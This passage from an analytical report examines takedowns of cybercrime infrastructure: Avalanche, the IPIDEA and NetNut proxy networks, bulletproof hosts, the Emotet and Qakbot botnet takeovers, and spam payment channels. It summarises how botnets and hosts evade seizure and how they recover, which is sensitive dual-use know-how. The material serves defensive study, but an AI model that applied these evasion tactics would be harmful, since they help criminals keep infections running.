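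On 30 November 2016, authorities from 30 countries searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers used by Avalanche. Hosting companies took another 221 offline after receiving abuse notices, so about 85 percent of the 260 servers did not have to be seized. Avalanche was a bulletproof service, but most of the companies hosting it evidently responded to complaints. Registries and other partners also blocked, seized or redirected more than 800,000 domain names.

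Almost all of these names were unregistered, so blocking them harmed nobody. A few thousand had owners, and many of those owners had nothing to do with malware. The Nymaim family generated short names that could match real words, such as arbres.com (*arbres* is French for "trees"). It also contained the address of the car rental company Sixt. Prosecutors therefore had to check the registered names before each yearly round of the takedown. Le Pochat and colleagues give these totals:

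| Round | Registered names | Innocent | Malicious | Already in a sinkhole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,719 | 1,397 | 1,145 | 1,177 |
| 2018 | 2,010 | 1,014 | 402 | 594 |
| 2019, covering the years to 2024 | 8,291 | 4,945 | 1,053 | 2,293 |

Seizing every registered name on the list would have affected more innocent owners than criminals in all three rounds, and nearly five times as many in the last. To reduce the work, Le Pochat and colleagues trained a model to sort the names and left the hardest ones to people. This combination correctly sorted 97.6 percent of the names from 2017 and 2018, and the model cut manual work in the 2019 round by 77 percent. An error rate of about one name in 40 is still serious for owners whose domains are wrongly seized, because getting them back can be slow and difficult.

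The yearly rounds were necessary because the operation did not remove any malware. INTERPOL had warned that the operation would only stop criminals from communicating with infected machines. In January 2020, machines at more than two million internet addresses were still trying to contact Avalanche. One computer can use many addresses over time, so this figure doesn't show that the botnet had grown from the 500,000 computers a day that INTERPOL reported in 2016. Still, anyone who gained control of the right domain name could have taken over a very large number of computers. To prevent this, defenders dealt with more than 4.3 million names over four rounds.

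The families had mixed fates. TeslaCrypt's operators had already shut it down and published the master decryption key in May 2016. Panda Banker was infecting new computers in 2018. Smoke Loader was still active in 2024, when it became a target of Operation Endgame, a police campaign against loaders. Avalanche's closure cut these families off from bots that relied on its names and relays, but their authors still had the code and could infect new computers using another host.

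### IPIDEA and NetNut

A residential proxy network rents out other people's home internet connections. A customer's traffic passes through a phone or television box in someone's house, so it reaches websites from an ordinary household address instead of the customer's own. Some devices come with the proxy software installed. Others get it inside an app, often without their owner's knowledge.

IPIDEA was among the largest of these networks. It sold access under at least 13 brands, including 922 Proxy, Luna Proxy and Radish VPN (The Hacker News, 2026). Its operators also controlled four software kits that app developers were paid to include in their products. A device with one of the kits first contacted a domain belonging to that kit and received a list of servers to connect to. The kits had different domains but shared a pool of about 7,400 servers (SecurityWeek, *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Proxy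 Network*).

The 7,400 shared servers were a poor target because there were so many and their number changed daily. In January 2026, Google instead took legal action against the dozens of domains used to direct devices to the servers and market the service. The internet company Cloudflare helped disable the domains, and Google set Android's built-in protection to remove apps containing the kits. Google estimated that the network lost millions of devices.

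More than 550 criminal and espionage groups had used IPIDEA that month. Most used it to hide the origin of their traffic, but the Kimwolf botnet's operators depended on its proxy connections to enter people's home networks and infect other devices there. Losing IPIDEA would therefore slow Kimwolf's growth without disconnecting the bots it already had, much as removing a loader does. Kimwolf's command servers required separate action. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the network company Lumen blocked more than 550 servers of Kimwolf and the related Aisuru botnet over four months. At first the operators recovered within hours each time.

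On 2 July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected to NetNut, another of the largest residential proxy networks. Google disabled accounts that NetNut had used to control devices. Krebs on Security reported in *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) that researchers had linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet that relays traffic through millions of television boxes. Alarum Technologies, the Israeli company that owns NetNut, promised to cooperate with investigators. Bleiberg reported in *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices* (2026) that the FBI was still investigating whether an Alarum subsidiary had helped link people's devices to the network.

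The two operations were connected because NetNut had gained many customers when IPIDEA went down. Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxy networks, told Krebs on Security (2026) that NetNut was also very common among resellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that operators with damaged networks, including IPIDEA, began buying capacity from competitors and reselling it, so they appeared to recover.

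This kind of recovery creates a new shared dependency. Suppose brands X and Y each have their own devices, and defenders have an independent 30 percent chance of removing each brand's network in a year. The chance that both brands lose service is 9 percent. If X loses its devices and rents all its capacity from Y, X's customers may notice little change, but X now fails whenever Y does, so the chance of losing both rises to 30 percent. X is safer only if it buys from several suppliers that are unlikely to fail together. Google concluded that a lasting disruption must target several connected providers. The six months between the two operations gave IPIDEA time to find suppliers, although any capacity it had bought from NetNut would have disappeared in July.

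### Did the devices disappear?

Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* tries to answer this with data. Layer3 Intel, which maintains a database of proxy addresses, had been sending about two million requests an hour through NetNut to see which addresses they came out of. It normally saw about 1.2 million different addresses an hour. As the service collapsed, the number of addresses fell below half its usual level by the morning of 3 July and below 1 percent by the morning of 4 July.

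Layer3 Intel then looked for the same addresses on other proxy networks. Within two weeks, 79 percent of those seen on NetNut in its last two days online had appeared on another network. But home IP addresses are constantly reassigned, so it repeated the measurement with a cutoff of 4 June, an ordinary day, and got 86 percent. It estimated that, of the 33 million addresses seen in NetNut's final month, the takedown had removed only about 1.06 million from the market beyond normal turnover.

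That estimate is probably too low. In June, 14 percent of the freshest addresses did not appear on any rival network, but many of them may still have been available through NetNut. After the takedown, addresses that had been available only through NetNut were unavailable from anyone, but the comparison treats their absence as normal turnover. The real loss among the freshest addresses was between 7 and 21 percent. Counting addresses is also different from counting devices, because a household's hijacked television box may share an address with a phone on another proxy network. Layer3 Intel also has a commercial interest in the subject and uses its figures to attack both Google and Bright Data, a large competitor of NetNut.

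Even at the top of that range, most of the addresses remained for sale. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground*, also from a company that sells proxy detection, reports a similar overlap. About nine in ten IPIDEA addresses were also in other providers' pools, and 46 percent of addresses across the industry were in more than one provider's pool.

Overlap like this doesn't necessarily let defenders take down several brands at once. Brands that use the same servers or domains all lose service when those go down. But if brands reach the same television box through separate software and servers, disabling one brand's servers leaves the box working for the rest. To remove the box from every brand's network at once, somebody has to clean or unplug it, and defenders would have to repeat that in millions of homes.

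### Bulletproof hosts in 2025 and 2026

Several recent operations against bulletproof hosts have taken place in Dutch data centres. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russia-based host, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline within days, according to SecurityWeek's *127 Servers of Bulletproof Hosting Service Zservers Seized by Dutch Police*. In November 2025 Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from a host that had appeared in more than 80 investigations since 2022. Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch police dismantle CrazyRDP bulletproof hosting used for cybercrime and CSAM distribution* identifies the host as CrazyRDP and says police had made no arrests.

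A host can outlast action against its owners, as Stark Industries did. In May 2025 the European Union sanctioned PQHosting, the Moldovan company behind Stark, for assisting Russian operations against Europe. News of the decision had leaked nearly two weeks earlier, and in that time Stark's network assets moved to a new brand under the Dutch company WorkTitans (Krebs on Security, 2026). The sanctions also did not cover MIRhosting, the Dutch provider that still connected the network to the internet.

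A year later, Dutch financial investigators arrested the men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting on suspicion of violating sanctions law, and seized more than 800 servers. MIRhosting's founder denied supporting cybercrime and said the equipment and customers had moved before the sanctions appeared. This timing matches the reported sequence of events, so the dispute is about motive.

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) gives some idea of how much these hosts still mattered. It counted newly observed botnet command servers from January to June 2026:

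- Stark's network had 931, the second-highest number of any network in the world, although it had not been in the top 20 in the previous half-year.
- Virtualine, another bulletproof host, was fifth with 382.
- Aeza, a Russian host under US sanctions since July 2025, had 204, only ten fewer than in the half-year before.

The figure for Stark is good evidence that the 2025 sanctions failed to shut down its network, but it shows little about the effect of the May 2026 seizure, because most of the counting period came before the seizure. Command servers worldwide fell by 30 percent over the same period, to 14,952. Large legitimate companies such as Alibaba and Tencent accounted for much of that drop, so it is weak evidence that action against bulletproof hosts worked.

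Estimates of how quickly criminals rebuild also need care. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* reports that a Europol operation took down 100 servers of the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) in July 2025, and suggests that the seizure of 800 less than a year later shows how fast the group recovered. But the 800 belonged to a hosting company with other customers, and nobody has shown how many the group was using.

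In October 2026 the US authorities seized virtualine.net, Virtualine's website. The host also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). It had advertised a protection plan for customers who were the subject of an official police request. Virtualine would move the customer's server to a shell company with no visible connection to it, and switch the server back on. Seizing the website makes it harder for Virtualine to find customers and take payments, but it does not switch off the servers that customers already rent. According to the department's announcement, Virtualine was still hosting an illegal site.

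In another case that month, Dutch police removed dozens of servers from a data centre in Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers of an unnamed bulletproof host (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*).

### Who else gets hurt, and how quickly hosts move

One raid produced information on 3,000 customers, which no investigation of a single malware family could have done. But a host's customers may not all be criminals. Police regarded CrazyRDP as a service solely for criminals, and if they were right, seizing everything did little collateral harm. The case of WorkTitans is less clear. After the raid it told customers that the data on the seized servers was lost for good, and MIRhosting's founder said that damaging a legitimate infrastructure company "will harm many people who have done nothing wrong". He has an interest in making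 that argument, but it could be true of some customers. The Avalanche prosecutors avoided much of this harm by examining registered domains individually, which is possible with a few thousand names but much harder with 800 servers whose contents are unknown until someone seizes them.

Cutting a host's connections is faster than seizing its servers and leaves innocent customers' data intact, but it also leaves the criminals with their data and gives investigators nothing to examine. Spamhaus assumed that the McColo shutdown had derailed police investigations of the criminals there. McColo's botnets were sending most of the world's spam, so stopping the harm immediately was probably worth more than the lost evidence. The case for waiting is stronger if the operators can easily move and investigators are close to identifying them, as they were with Avalanche.

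A host that knows action against it is coming can prepare. Stark had nearly two weeks' notice of the sanctions and used the time to transfer its network to new ownership. McColo found a new connection within four days of losing its old ones, and it went offline again only because Telia was willing to cut it off on a weekend.

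## Taking over a family's command servers: Emotet and Qakbot

When the hosting company McColo went offline, its customers' bots kept trying to connect to their operators, and many eventually succeeded. Police tried to prevent that in two later operations, against Emotet in January 2021 and Qakbot in August 2023. They took over each botnet's command servers and used them to send the bots a file that cut them off from their operators. The file worked on the machines it reached, but it didn't stop the people who had written the malware, and Emotet was infecting computers again within ten months.

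### Finding Emotet's upper servers

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking trojan and grew into a loader whose operators sold access to infected computers. The FBI's investigation began with a school district in North Carolina, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. A 2017 infection disabled the district's network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million.

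The German investigation started from a server in Brazil, as the Frankfurt prosecutor Linda Bertram explained in *Gefangen im Netz* (2022). The server hosted malware connected with Emotet, which was being downloaded from it, and anyone could read its log files. The logs led to a machine in Germany, which investigators put under surveillance. That machine was a dead end, but the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) found better leads by analysing the malware itself, and wiretaps on many other servers followed.

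The investigators found three tiers of servers, which an FBI agent described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Tier 1 consisted mostly of hacked web servers whose owners apparently didn't know about the hack. The criminals rented the servers in Tiers 2 and 3. Each bot carried a list of dozens of Tier 1 addresses and tried them in turn about every fifteen minutes. Tiers 1 and 2 mainly passed encrypted traffic along, while Tier 3 held the control panels the operators used to give orders.

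The upper servers were therefore the better target, since every order passed through them.

### Getting permission in several countries

Authorities in eight countries took part in the action, and each needed a legal basis for its part. German law had no standard order for redirecting the traffic of a botnet whose addresses kept changing, so prosecutors obtained what Bertram calls a hybrid order. It combined elements of a seizure with the use of technical tools and extended to systems that investigators discovered later. The prosecutors also had to ask the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania for legal assistance. They drafted the requests with colleagues there because a measure that one country allows may have no equivalent in another. The Dutch could rely on a new law that lets police hack into computers.

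In the United States, the FBI used Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one magistrate judge authorise remote searches of computers that criminals have damaged, provided the computers are in five or more districts. FBI agents had not placed any file on Emotet's servers, since a foreign police force had done that abroad. They sought a warrant anyway, in case a court decided that the two forces were working as a joint venture. By 22 February 2021 the FBI had used up three warrants and was asking for a fourth, to cover another fourteen days.

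### The action of 26 January 2021

Police took control of the upper servers on 26 January and announced it the next day. Published counts of the servers vary widely:

- Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) gives several hundred for the whole infrastructure.
- Britain's National Crime Agency counted about 700 command servers taken offline, as WeLiveSecurity reports.
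- Roman Hüssy, who runs a public tracker of botnet controllers, told Krebs on Security (2021) that 98 had been active before 25 January and that the tracker now listed 20. Some of those 20 may already have been in police hands.
- German police seized 17 servers, and Dutch police said that two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands.

The larger figures probably include many relays and servers that the tracker did not count as active controllers. The Dutch figure matters most for the method, because the police needed control of the servers that supplied updates. They could leave hacked relays for their owners to clean up. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about compromised addresses on their networks and notified authorities in more than 50 countries.

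Police replaced the malware on an Emotet update server with a file of their own. Bots downloaded it during an update that Emotet's operators had already scheduled. The file gave each bot new encryption keys and replaced its list of command servers with a list of police servers. The police servers forwarded nothing and recorded the addresses of the computers that connected, so that someone could warn the owners.

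Police also targeted Emotet's means of recovery. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021) reports that a researcher who took part told the magazine WIRED they had found and taken all of the operators' backups. But Haas, an analyst at the security company Cofense, thought the operators very likely still had copies of the data stolen from victims. Ukrainian police raided a home and seized computers, cash and what looked like gold bars. They also identified two Ukrainians who had kept the infrastructure running. The core group, which most observers placed in Russia, remained free.

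### Why the bots accepted a police update

A bot cannot detect who controls its command server. In the Heron example, taking over one address was not enough to give orders without the operator's signing key. Anyone who has that key, or controls the server that signs the updates, can give any order the operator could. The bots collect the order at their next check-in, so the police don't need to know where the infected computers are or who owns them.

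This makes an update channel an unusual shared dependency. Seizing a hosting company stops copies from receiving orders, but an update can also change what each copy does afterwards. Ordinary sinkholes leave the malware trying to reach its operator, so defenders had to keep blocking Avalanche's domain names year after year. An Emotet bot that had received the police file tried to reach police servers instead.

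However, the channel reaches only computers that are switched on and still in contact with the servers, and these were a small share of the computers that had appeared infected. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to be infected at some time between 1 April 2020 and 22 January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. By 19 February, only about 2,000 American computers had received the file. A live bot checked in every 15 minutes, so few of the others can just have been slow to check in. Most were probably switched off, cleaned or cut off from the servers, and some may have been the same machine under a different address.

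Sources disagree on the worldwide total. German police counted more than 50,000 systems redirected to their servers, while WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) says the removal command reached roughly one million. The American figures support the German count. About 4.4 percent of the American computers had received the file by mid-February, and the same share of the 1.6 million worldwide would be about 71,000. This check is crude because rates in other countries may have differed, but a total of one million would require a rate about fourteen times the American one.

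### Three months in quarantine

Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the police file for the security company Malwarebytes, found that it checked the computer's date. Until 25 April 2021 it ran a version of Emotet that contacted the police servers. After that it would run a routine to remove Emotet.

SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the BKA's explanation that it needed to identify affected systems to secure evidence and let their owners clean them fully. Hasherezade and Segura likewise thought administrators needed time to investigate and check for other infections. An owner who found Emotet had a reason to look for whatever it had installed, and immediate removal would have destroyed the most obvious sign that other malware might be present.

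Waiting had a drawback in principle, since police left a criminal program running on private computers for three months when they could have stopped it. The practical danger was small as long as the police kept control of the servers and keys. On 25 April the police's file stopped Emotet and deleted the settings that would have restarted it. It failed to move the Emotet file to another folder, so the Emotet file stayed on the disk, inactive.

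### Qakbot, August 2023

Qakbot had a similar hierarchy, but its lowest tier was made up of victims' computers. The operators had turned some infected machines into relays by installing an extra module. Each ordinary bot had the addresses of 10 to 20 relays and contacted them every one to four minutes, according to an FBI affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). The two tiers above were rented servers outside the United States.

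The FBI had gained access to computers that Qakbot's administrators used and had the botnet's encryption keys. On 21 August 2023, it applied for a warrant in Los Angeles under the rule it had used for Emotet. It also asked the court to let it delay notifying owners for thirty days after the operation, arguing that earlier notice would alert the administrators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023) shows that the FBI applied for a separate warrant on 23 August to empty 20 cryptocurrency wallets.

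The affidavit sets out the plan in four steps:

1. Agents would identify the computers then acting as relays.
2. Using Qakbot's own commands and keys, they would tell each relay to replace its relay module with an FBI version. This contained a new key, so the administrators could no longer communicate with the relay.
3. They would tell the relays to send traffic to an FBI server instead of the second tier.
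4. When the other infected computers checked in, the FBI server would tell them to download an uninstaller.

Researchers at the security company Secureworks were watching the botnet at the time. Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* (2023) reports that the file began reaching infected machines at 23:27 UTC on 25 August. It sent Qakbot a shutdown command that the malware's developers had built in for their own use. Qakbot set itself to restart only when it detected that the user was shutting down the computer. The file stopped Qakbot before it could do this, so it did not run again when the computer was switched back on.

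At about the same time, the gang's upper servers stopped responding, and replacements took over some of their work. Secureworks noted that the replacements needed a certificate that could sign messages, and concluded that somebody had obtained the certificates for a good purpose. The certificates set the operation apart from an ordinary server seizure, because with the hardware alone the FBI could have shut down Qakbot's servers but could not have sent messages in Qakbot's name.

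The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. Investigators had identified these computers as infected between September 2022 and mid-June 2023, and the number that received the uninstaller may have been much smaller. Krebs on Security (2023) wrote of tens of thousands of cleaned machines. Authorities in seven countries took part and seized more than 50 servers, along with $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from the operators. The department would not say whether anyone had been arrested.

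### The malware that stayed

Neither file removed the other malware that Emotet or Qakbot had installed, partly because malware runs independently of the loader that delivered it, as Dyre did after Upatre installed it. An order to shut down Emotet therefore had no effect on TrickBot, a banking trojan that Emotet often delivered.

But in principle the police could have sent a removal tool for TrickBot through Emotet. Removing other families this way would have required a separate tool for each one, tested against many versions and many kinds of computer. It would also have gone well beyond the warrants. The FBI had told the courts that its files would disconnect computers from one botnet and leave other malware alone. For Qakbot, it had tested its software extensively and reviewed the source code to make sure the software would affect nothing else on the machine.

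The omission left owners exposed, because a ransomware gang that had already bought access to a company through Emotet no longer needed Emotet. On the day of the Emotet announcement, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that TrickBot and Qakbot infections delivered by Emotet were still active and often led to the ransomware Ryuk and Egregor.

### Emotet comes back through TrickBot

Haas predicted in January 2021 that Emotet would probably return within the year, and that its operators could use their close relationship with TrickBot's operators to do it. Both predictions came true.

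TrickBot had survived a takedown in October 2020. Microsoft, ESET, Symantec and telecommunications companies disabled 94 percent of its core servers, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) of the security company Check Point. Unlike Emotet, TrickBot had a fallback channel, and Haas reports that it was operating again within a few weeks. Check Point saw more than 140,000 new TrickBot victims over about the next year.

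On Sunday 14 November 2021, at about 21:26 UTC, researchers monitoring TrickBot saw its bots trying to download a new file, which their automated systems identified as Emotet. Emotet was thought to be defunct, so the researchers checked by hand. According to cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021), the new program communicated much as Emotet had and disguised its code in the same distinctive style, but it used different encryption and carried a list of 20 command servers. A time stamp suggested that someone had compiled it about 35 minutes before the researchers saw it.

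Within a day, on 15 November, Duncan (2021) reported new Emotet spam in *Emotet Returns*, after months of seeing only leftovers from the old infrastructure. Unit 42 (2021), the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported that Emotet was now running as two separate botnets. By December, Check Point was measuring Emotet activity of at least half its January 2021 level.

The evidence that this was Emotet is strong, because several groups saw it independently and the code matched. It is less clear who was in charge. The new program contained new changes, so whoever compiled it had the source code and knew how to modify it. That could have been the original operators or people they had passed the business to, a possibility Haas raised at the time of the takedown.

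The takedown still had a lasting effect. There is no sign that the operators recovered the old bots, whose addresses and keys the police had replaced. They had to build a new botnet, which TrickBot helped them start by installing Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet may have originally installed TrickBot on some of these computers, but TrickBot had infected so many new victims since 2020 that we can't assume this was true of most of them.

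TrickBot began delivering Emotet after years of being delivered by it. Since either could be used to reinstall the other, a lasting takedown of one required both to be out of action at once. The two were never down together, because TrickBot recovered within weeks of its takedown in October 2020 and Emotet was not taken down until the following January. If defenders had taken down both in the same week, Emotet's operators would have had to find another loader or start again with spam, which they might well have managed, but more slowly.

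TrickBot also relied heavily on a few addresses. Of the 1,061 that Check Point tracked across its campaigns, eight each served up to 61 campaigns and had been in use for at least five months. Those eight would have been an obvious place to start, although the October operation had shown that removing most of TrickBot's servers was not enough.

### What Qakbot's operators did next

Qakbot's bots disappeared more quickly than Emotet's had, but its customers and alleged leader remained. The journalist Jessica Lyons writes that the botnet was back three months later, which would be late November 2023. In May 2025, U.S. prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian living in Moscow, with leading the Qakbot group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges that the group carried on after the takedown, using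 other tactics instead of relying on a botnet.

One of these was the "spam bomb", which did not require any Qakbot bots. Members of the group allegedly signed up employees of a chosen company for huge numbers of email subscriptions, then contacted them posing as technical staff who could fix the problem. They did this to persuade an employee to run malicious code or give them access to the company's computers.

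The two accounts are compatible, because the malware could have resurfaced on a modest scale while the group earned its money in other ways. The evidence for the second account is much more specific. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025) alleges that Gallyamov received about 19.8 bitcoin on 17 January 2025 as a share of a ransom that a Pennsylvania technology company paid after a Black Basta ransomware attack. A week later, he allegedly received 9.4 bitcoin from a Maryland insurance company that had suffered a Cactus attack. No court has ruled on these allegations.

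In April 2025 the FBI seized more than 30 additional bitcoin. Prosecutors then asked a court to declare over $24 million in seized cryptocurrency forfeited, so that the money could eventually go back to victims. They described these steps as part of the effort that included Operation Endgame.

The indictment also shows that the business survived changes among its customers. The ransomware payments it lists came from Conti attacks until January 2022 and from attacks by Black Basta, thought to be an offshoot of Conti, between May 2022 and March 2023. The supplier could earn a lot from each attack. In one 2021 case, the victim paid about $100,000, and roughly $48,000 of it went to an address that a Qakbot administrator had provided.

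These groups lost a major supplier in the takedown. Qakbot had accounted for nearly a third of the loader activity that the security company ReliaQuest saw in the first half of 2023, and US Attorney Martin Estrada linked it to 40 ransomware attacks over eighteen months. Some attacks that would have started with Qakbot presumably never happened. But Black Basta kept its own malware, and by January 2025 the same alleged supplier was again providing it with victims. Ransomware attacks had also continued after Emotet disappeared in 2021. The FBI knew of around 400 organisations that Conti had attacked by September of that year, and TrickBot was one of the ways Conti got into networks.

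Spam bombing requires criminals to research each company and talk to its employees, whereas Qakbot could infect thousands of computers through automated email. The takedown may therefore have considerably reduced the number of potential victims while leaving the most profitable ones within reach.

### Changing software on a victim's computer

In both operations, police changed programs on the computers of people who were not suspected of anything and had not consented. An expert quoted in CPO Magazine warned that privacy advocates might see the Emotet removal as an unwarranted intrusion, that it might damage a computer with an unusual configuration, and that hostile states might copy the method and pass off their own hacking as a clean-up.

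The Qakbot takedown raises another difficulty, because the FBI used some victims' computers to reach others. It replaced the relay module on those machines and sent the uninstaller through them. For a time, their owners unknowingly took part in the police operation, and the FBI had asked for permission to delay telling them.

The American warrants also fit the action somewhat awkwardly. They authorised agents to search computers and to seize or copy information such as keys, server lists and addresses. Neither application included a request for a general power to alter software, and the warrants allowed changes only through an exception for whatever the accompanying affidavit described. For Emotet, the exception covered the new keys and the new server list. The affidavit of February 2021 does not mention the removal in April, and WaterISAC noted some uncertainty over whether that removal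 covered computers in the United States. The Qakbot warrant also applied only to computers in the United States, though the FBI expected computers worldwide to download its file.

One argument for acting is that most victims don't know they are infected and would be very hard to contact in time. An IP address identifies a connection, and police usually need the internet provider to tell them whose it is. Meanwhile, the operators can install ransomware within minutes. If police seize the servers but leave the computers infected, anyone who regains control of the botnet also gains control of those computers. The intrusion was also narrow. The files collected no personal content and altered only what the criminals had put on the computers, and the police servers passed nothing on.

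That answer to the complaint about intrusion is convincing, at least for a loader used by ransomware gangs, but it is less convincing on the risk of damage. Police tested the software, yet a step in even the simple Emotet removal routine failed. The failure was harmless, but nobody can test a file on every computer that will run it. The worry about hostile states has no complete answer. Publishing the court documents lets others check afterwards what a democratic government did, but a state that wants to disguise an attack can publish documents too.

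Courts and police have grown used to the method. In 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) sought permission to make computers infected with North Korean malware called Joanap connect to FBI machines. In April 2021 the FBI deleted hundreds of hidden access programs from Microsoft email servers without the server owners' consent. It removed the Russian espionage malware Snake in May 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* invoked the same rule for home and small-office routers infected by the KV Botnet.

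Germany is trying to define such powers more clearly in law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill sent to parliament in June, would let the two federal police forces read, delete or change data connected with an attack, even without the owner's knowledge. They would have to limit the changes to such data as far as possible, and reverse them afterwards unless that defeated the purpose. They could collect data from a private computer without consent only if there were an urgent danger, such as a threat to many people's systems, and would normally need a court order. In an emergency the police could act first, but the order would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days.

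*Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr*, a motion against the bill in the Deutscher Bundestag, calls the powers a massive intrusion and argues that they clearly exceed what the constitution permits. The industry association Bitkom (2026) accepts that the state needs better capabilities but says the government's revisions addressed only some of its criticisms. In *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, Dobrindt (2026) defends the bill as a switch from investigating attacks to stopping them.

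The bill may be hard to apply to operations like the one against Emotet because, for private computers, the Federal Police's application to the court would have to identify the connection or device concerned. A botnet update goes to whichever machines check in, and police may learn their addresses only when they do. The Emotet prosecutors dealt with a related problem by obtaining an order that extended to newly discovered systems.

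The bill would also widen what police may remove. Its definition covers data belonging to malicious programs in general, which seems broad enough to include malware installed by a loader. With that power, the BKA might have been able to remove TrickBot from the same computers as Emotet. That would have closed off part of Emotet's route back, but police would also have had to run more software on more victims' computers, where more could have gone wrong.

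## Cutting off payment channels

Closing a payment channel, meaning the bank account, card processor or exchange through which malware operators receive money, threatens their future income, whereas the FBI's 2023 seizure of $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from Qakbot's operators took money they had already earned. Closing one channel can also disrupt several operations that share no servers, because few banks will knowingly handle this kind of business and the operations may rely on the same one.

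### From a spam email to a bank in Baku

*Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traces a Viagra advertisement that the Grum botnet delivered on 27 October 2010. The advertisement linked to an online shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop's domain name came from a Russian registrar, its name server was in China, its web server was in Brazil and its payment page was in Turkey. The card payment went to Azerigazbank in Baku, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

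Shops like this belonged to affiliate programs, which supplied the website, payment service and delivery, and typically paid spammers 30 to 50 percent of the sales they brought in. When someone buys pills by card, the customer's bank sends the money through the Visa or Mastercard network to the seller's bank, called the acquiring bank. If the acquiring bank closes the seller's account, the shop can't take cards and the spammer earns no commission.

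To find out how many banks were involved, Levchenko and colleagues gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam. Some came from bots they ran in a controlled environment, including Cutwail, Grum, Mega-D and Rustock. Their software visited the sites and grouped them by their page code, which tied about 69,000 domains to 45 affiliate programs selling medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software. They then placed test orders with the major programs, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised, and the researchers identified the merchant's bank from the card issuer's records.

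There were only 13 such banks. Three of them served more than 95 percent of the advertising, weighted by spam volume. Azerigazbank, which six affiliate programs used, served over 60 percent by itself. The figures are estimates because they assume every site in a program used the bank identified through test purchases. They also measure advertising, not sales.

Domain names were concentrated too, and a single Russian registrar, NauNet, handled almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But domains and servers were easier to replace than payment accounts. A spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent a server for as little as $30 a month. Levchenko and colleagues could not find any payment company willing to open an account for such a seller in less than five days, and the companies that would open one held back part of the seller's money in case of trouble.

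The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but almost always to another bank on the original list. The only new bank was Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, and three of the largest pharmacy programs moved there in late January 2011. A follow-up study suggested that these programs shared a payment provider that arranged the accounts. If so, the provider was a less visible but more important dependency than the bank, because it could move all of its customers together.

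### When card companies acted on complaints

That follow-up, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), covered 40 affiliate programs over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, and 429 successful purchases through 30 banks. By then, brand owners had begun making test purchases of counterfeits of their own products and sending the evidence to the card network. The network identified the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the seller or face fines.

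McCoy and colleagues obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account was no longer in use within 30 days. They then looked at the next purchase from the same program, and compared the results with those for accounts that had disappeared without a known complaint:

| Next purchase after an account disappeared | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
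|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly forced pharmacies to change banks. A pharmacy was no more likely to be cut off completely after a complaint than after losing an account for another reason. Moving was still expensive, because banks commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost the account could forfeit all the money held, often more than $1 million.

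Software sellers did much worse, although the sample was only 16 accounts. From November 2011, one large manufacturer complained about every program it could find, and then about each new account the programs opened. A bank or payment provider that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost at once. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for such software. A week later, someone on the same forum reported that all the programs had closed.

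That was a slight exaggeration, because two programs kept their banks by dropping the manufacturer's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, and the other owners had not joined in. More of the pharmacies survived, but some began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out test buyers, and one spammer reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Many sellers also started lying to the banks about what they sold. In 2010, close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct category, but by the last two months of the study about 70 percent carried a false one. A false category gave a bank grounds to close the account whether or not a brand owner complained.

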